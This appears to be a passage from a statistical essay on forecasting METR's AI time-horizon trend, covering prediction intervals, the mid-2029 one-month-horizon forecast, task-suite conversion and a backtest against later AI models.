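The line's values are calculated backward from mid-2029, the paper's forecast date for the trend to reach 167 hours. Near the data, most of the uncertainty comes from the scatter of individual AI models around the line, so the prediction interval is much wider than the interval for the line. By mid-2029, uncertainty in the slope matters almost as much as the scatter, so the two intervals are closer in width.

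The shaded region on the paper's main chart shows uncertainty in the trendline, estimated by resampling tasks and runs while holding the set of AI models fixed. Many points can therefore lie outside it without indicating an error. Epoch AI's band around its index line also includes the scatter of points around the line, so it is closer to a prediction interval. To get a prediction interval from a bootstrap, an analyst takes the value of each resample's line at the chosen date, adds a randomly drawn deviation (enlarged because residuals from a fitted line tend to be too small), and reports percentiles of the results.

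Some uses need only the slope. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulates whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional computing hardware or human researchers. The simulation draws one input, the growth rate of time horizons, from a range based on METR's doubling times of 107 to 161 days. A range for the slope is the right kind to use here, but this one leaves out the scatter between AI models and any change in the trend. It also excludes the long-run doubling time of 196 days, which would cut Tadepalli's central estimate for the capability condition from 3.45 to 2.3, still above the required 1.

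### The forecast of a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees begin to create economic value after roughly that long. In each of the 10,000 perturbations per source of error described earlier, they solved for the date at which the refitted line reaches *H* = 167 hours:

$$d=\frac{\log_2 H-a}{b}$$

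The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. At the 95% level used for the doubling time, the interval would be about three years wide if the dates were normally distributed.

The paper's introduction puts the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but its discussion gives an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The second range matches the stated width of two years. A higher confidence level wouldn't explain the later end date, because it would also move the start date. A rough check also supports mid-2030. Combining the errors from tasks, runs and AI models makes the slope uncertain by about ±15% at the 80% level. Over the six years from the average release date to mid-2029, that is ±0.9 years.

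These are the dates when the trendline reaches a one-month time horizon, but the first AI model to reach it will probably be above the line. A model 0.75 doublings above the line gets there five months before the line does.

The forecast also leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks represent real work, which the chart's caption describes as "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". The forecasters think that training for long sequences of actions, and later the automation of AI research, are more likely to speed up the trend than slow it down, while they expect limits on computing power to slow it. If the 2024–2025 trend continued instead, their median date would be in 2027 or even late 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that extrapolation in general assumes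 continuity and can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

An example in Kwa's January post for METR shows how much a change in the trend could matter. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project has a parameter for how quickly successive doublings get easier. Changing that parameter alone moves the predicted date of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data for estimating it.

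One commenter estimated the chance of a break in the trend using Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, after *k* successes in *k* trials, the next trial succeeds with probability (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). If the trend has held for six years, the chance that it holds for another is 7/8. The chance that it holds for two more is 7/8 × 8/9, so the probability of a break is 22% within two years and 36% within four. The rule treats each year as a separate test that the trend passed, which is doubtful given the evidence of a bend in 2024, and it doesn't estimate how large a break would be. But a probability of about one third is too large to leave out of a forecast for 2029.

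Other published forecast intervals include even fewer sources of uncertainty. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their benchmark scale to October 2028 and converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Adding three years of growth to GPT-5's ability of 2.65, at either end of their slope interval (0.45 or 0.67 units a year), reproduces both endpoints. The interval therefore includes only the slope's uncertainty and omits the scatter between AI models and the error in the conversion to hours. The same calculation with their central slope of 0.55 gives about eight weeks, so the published 17 is inconsistent with the interval's endpoints. Their weeks are 168 hours long, so eight weeks is about 1,330 hours, or eight of METR's working months.

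### Errors in level and errors in slope

In the o1 example from Kwa and colleagues, halving every horizon delays the one-month date by 0.6 years, and doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8. The general formulas explain why. If *T* is the doubling time and *h* the current horizon, the date is *T* log₂(*H*/*h*) away. Then

$$\text{horizons too long by a factor }k:\ \ T\log_2 k\qquad\qquad \text{doubling time too short by a factor }m:\ \ (m-1)\,T\log_2\frac Hh$$

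The first delay is the same however distant the target is, while the second grows with every doubling still to come.

The comparison is a little unfair to the slope, because the data make an error of that size very unlikely. The paper's 95% interval ends at 240 days, only 16% above the estimate. A 16% error would delay the date in the example by about 0.8 years, roughly as much as horizons that are 2.4 times too long. Errors in level can also be much larger than a factor of two:

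| Reason the relevant horizon might be shorter | Factor | Delay with a 207-day doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| A typical error in one AI model's horizon | 2 | 0.6 years |
| The work is done by people who know the code | 5 to 18 | 1.3 to 2.4 years |
| The paper's own example of a large measurement error | 10 | 1.9 years |
| The work requires operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 | 3.0 to 3.8 years |

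The second row comes from a small test on issues in METR's own code, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. An employer comparing AI models with experienced staff should therefore expect a shorter horizon than the headline figure. All the delays assume that the horizon grows equally fast on the other kind of work, which is uncertain.

The faster the trend, the less an error in its level shifts the forecast date. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss finds 80% horizons about ten times shorter than METR's but estimates that this changes the forecast dates by no more than about a year. At his doubling time of 4.3 months, a tenfold increase takes 1.2 years.

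### Claude Opus 4.6 against the forecast

The simplest check starts from o3, the newest model in the 2025 paper, which had a horizon of 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 295 days later, in February 2026. A 207-day doubling time implies 1.4 doublings in that period and so a horizon of about five hours, but METR measured 12 hours.

Starting from o3 brings the forecast closer to the measured horizon, because o3 was already well above the trendline. The line predicts 2.6 hours for February 2026, so the measured horizon of 12 hours is 4.6 times as long, a gap of 2.2 doublings. The 95% prediction interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.4 hours. Adding the paper's ±19% uncertainty from tasks and runs widens it to between 0.6 and 11 hours, and the measured horizon is still just outside.

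However, the forecast came from the old task suite and the 12 hours from the current one. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, used seven AI models measured on both suites to estimate that one doubling on the old suite corresponds to 1.206 doublings on the current one, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A line with that slope, drawn through the average of the seven AI models in METR's January table, converts 12 hours on the current suite to about eight on the old, which is inside the prediction interval.

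The conversion is rough, since the ends of Costa's interval give about 12 and six hours. It is also an extrapolation, because none of the seven AI models has a horizon above 320 minutes. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 AI models measured on both suites, if they were as noisy and as spread out as these seven.

Changing the suite also moves the forecast date. By the same conversion, 167 hours on the current suite corresponds to about 70 hours on the old one, which the old trendline reaches eight or nine months before mid-2029. This supports Costa's main argument that a dated forecast is about a particular version of the measuring instrument as well as about AI models. Nobody can yet check the date on either suite, because their longest tasks take people 30 hours.

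### What one miss can show

A 95% prediction interval should miss one AI model in twenty even if the trend never changes. A single miss is more informative when there is a rival forecast to compare it with.

The long-run line, converted to the current suite, predicts a horizon of about 3.2 hours for February 2026. A line through the seven AI models in the January table has a doubling time of 138 days and predicts 7.1 hours. Both forecasts use only horizons published before METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February. Opus 4.6's measured horizon of 12 hours is 1.9 doublings above the slower forecast and 0.8 above the faster one. If errors around either forecast are normal with a standard deviation of one doubling, this measurement is about five times as likely under the faster trend.

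That is useful evidence, but most of it can depend on a few tasks. METR got a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes from its private tasks alone, and that result is only about twice as likely under the faster trend as under the slower one.

A single high point is also consistent with either a steeper trend or a one-time jump. If Claude Opus 4.6 was a one-time jump and growth continues at the old pace, a similarly placed AI model in February 2027 would have a horizon of about 41 hours, but if the doubling time is now 131 days, it would be 83 hours. Telling these apart will require longer tasks than the current suite contains.

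### Backtesting

Backtesting checks a forecasting method on data that already exist. The analyst fits the line to early AI models, makes prediction intervals for later models, and counts how many of those later models fall inside their intervals. Repeating this from several starting dates shows whether one forecast succeeded by luck.

*Bootstrap prediction intervals for the age distribution of life-table death counts* (2025) shows the usual design with Australian death records. It fits the years 1921 to 2000 and forecasts the next 20, then repeatedly adds one year to the data and forecasts again through 2020. This produces 20 forecasts for one year ahead, 19 for two years ahead, and only one for 20 years ahead.

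METR's later measurements allow a small backtest of the 2025 trendline. Eight AI models in the January table from METR came out after o3 and have horizons on the old suite, so no conversion is needed:

| AI model | Released in 2025 | Line's value (minutes) | Measured (minutes) | Gap (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May | 66 | 75 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 66 | 86 | +0.4 |
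| Grok 4 | July | 77 | 109 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | 85 | 114 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5 | August | 85 | 138 | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 102 | 122 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 121 | 173 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 123 | 289 | +1.2 |

The prediction interval is about ±1.8 doublings at these dates, so it contains all eight results. This is a weak test of coverage, because even if the results were independent, an interval with a true coverage of 80% would contain all eight 17% of the time.

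The direction of the gaps is more worrying for the forecast, since all eight AI models are above the line. Three of them (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) didn't even set a record, so one might have expected them to fall below a frontier trendline. The AI models share tasks and often developers, so this pattern is weaker evidence than eight heads in a row. The line's height is also approximate, because the table uses 1 July for "mid-2029". Moving that date three months earlier would lower every gap by 0.4 doublings and put about half of the AI models below the line. A count of hits should therefore come with the average gap, here +0.5 doublings, and a note of whether the gaps grow over time.

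A fair backtest uses only what the forecaster could have known, so it can't fit a trend to old dates using horizons that were revised later. For example, the paper gave o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, but the January table gives 94 minutes on the old suite.

Published tests of AI trendlines have mostly compared growth rates or curve shapes. Epoch AI used the six-month forecasts described earlier to rank eight curve shapes by how well they predicted. Kwa and colleagues tested a trend backwards in time by fitting a line to AI models from 2023 to 2025, without the short questions, and comparing it with the full series since 2019. The doubling times were 172 and 207 days, a difference within the margin of error. Over the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, however, that difference amounts to about 1.5 doublings, or a factor of 2.8. Agreement within such wide margins doesn't show that a forecast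 several years ahead will be accurate.

Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test. The paper's one-month forecast extended about four years ahead, and METR's series then covered only six years. A four-year forecast made early enough to check would have relied on little more than GPT-2 and GPT-3.

An analyst can instead measure errors over short periods and assume how they grow with forecast distance. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) builds its prediction intervals from past errors in life expectancy forecasts and widens them with the square root of the forecast distance. The square-root rule suits errors that accumulate like a random walk, where each period adds an unrelated deviation. If the estimated slope is wrong, the error grows in proportion to the distance instead. Suppose six-month forecasts of the time horizon typically miss by half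 a doubling. Four years ahead, the typical miss would be 1.4 doublings under the square-root rule and four doublings if the whole error came from the slope. With a 207-day doubling time, the date when the horizon reaches one month would shift by about ten months in the first case and more than two years in the second.
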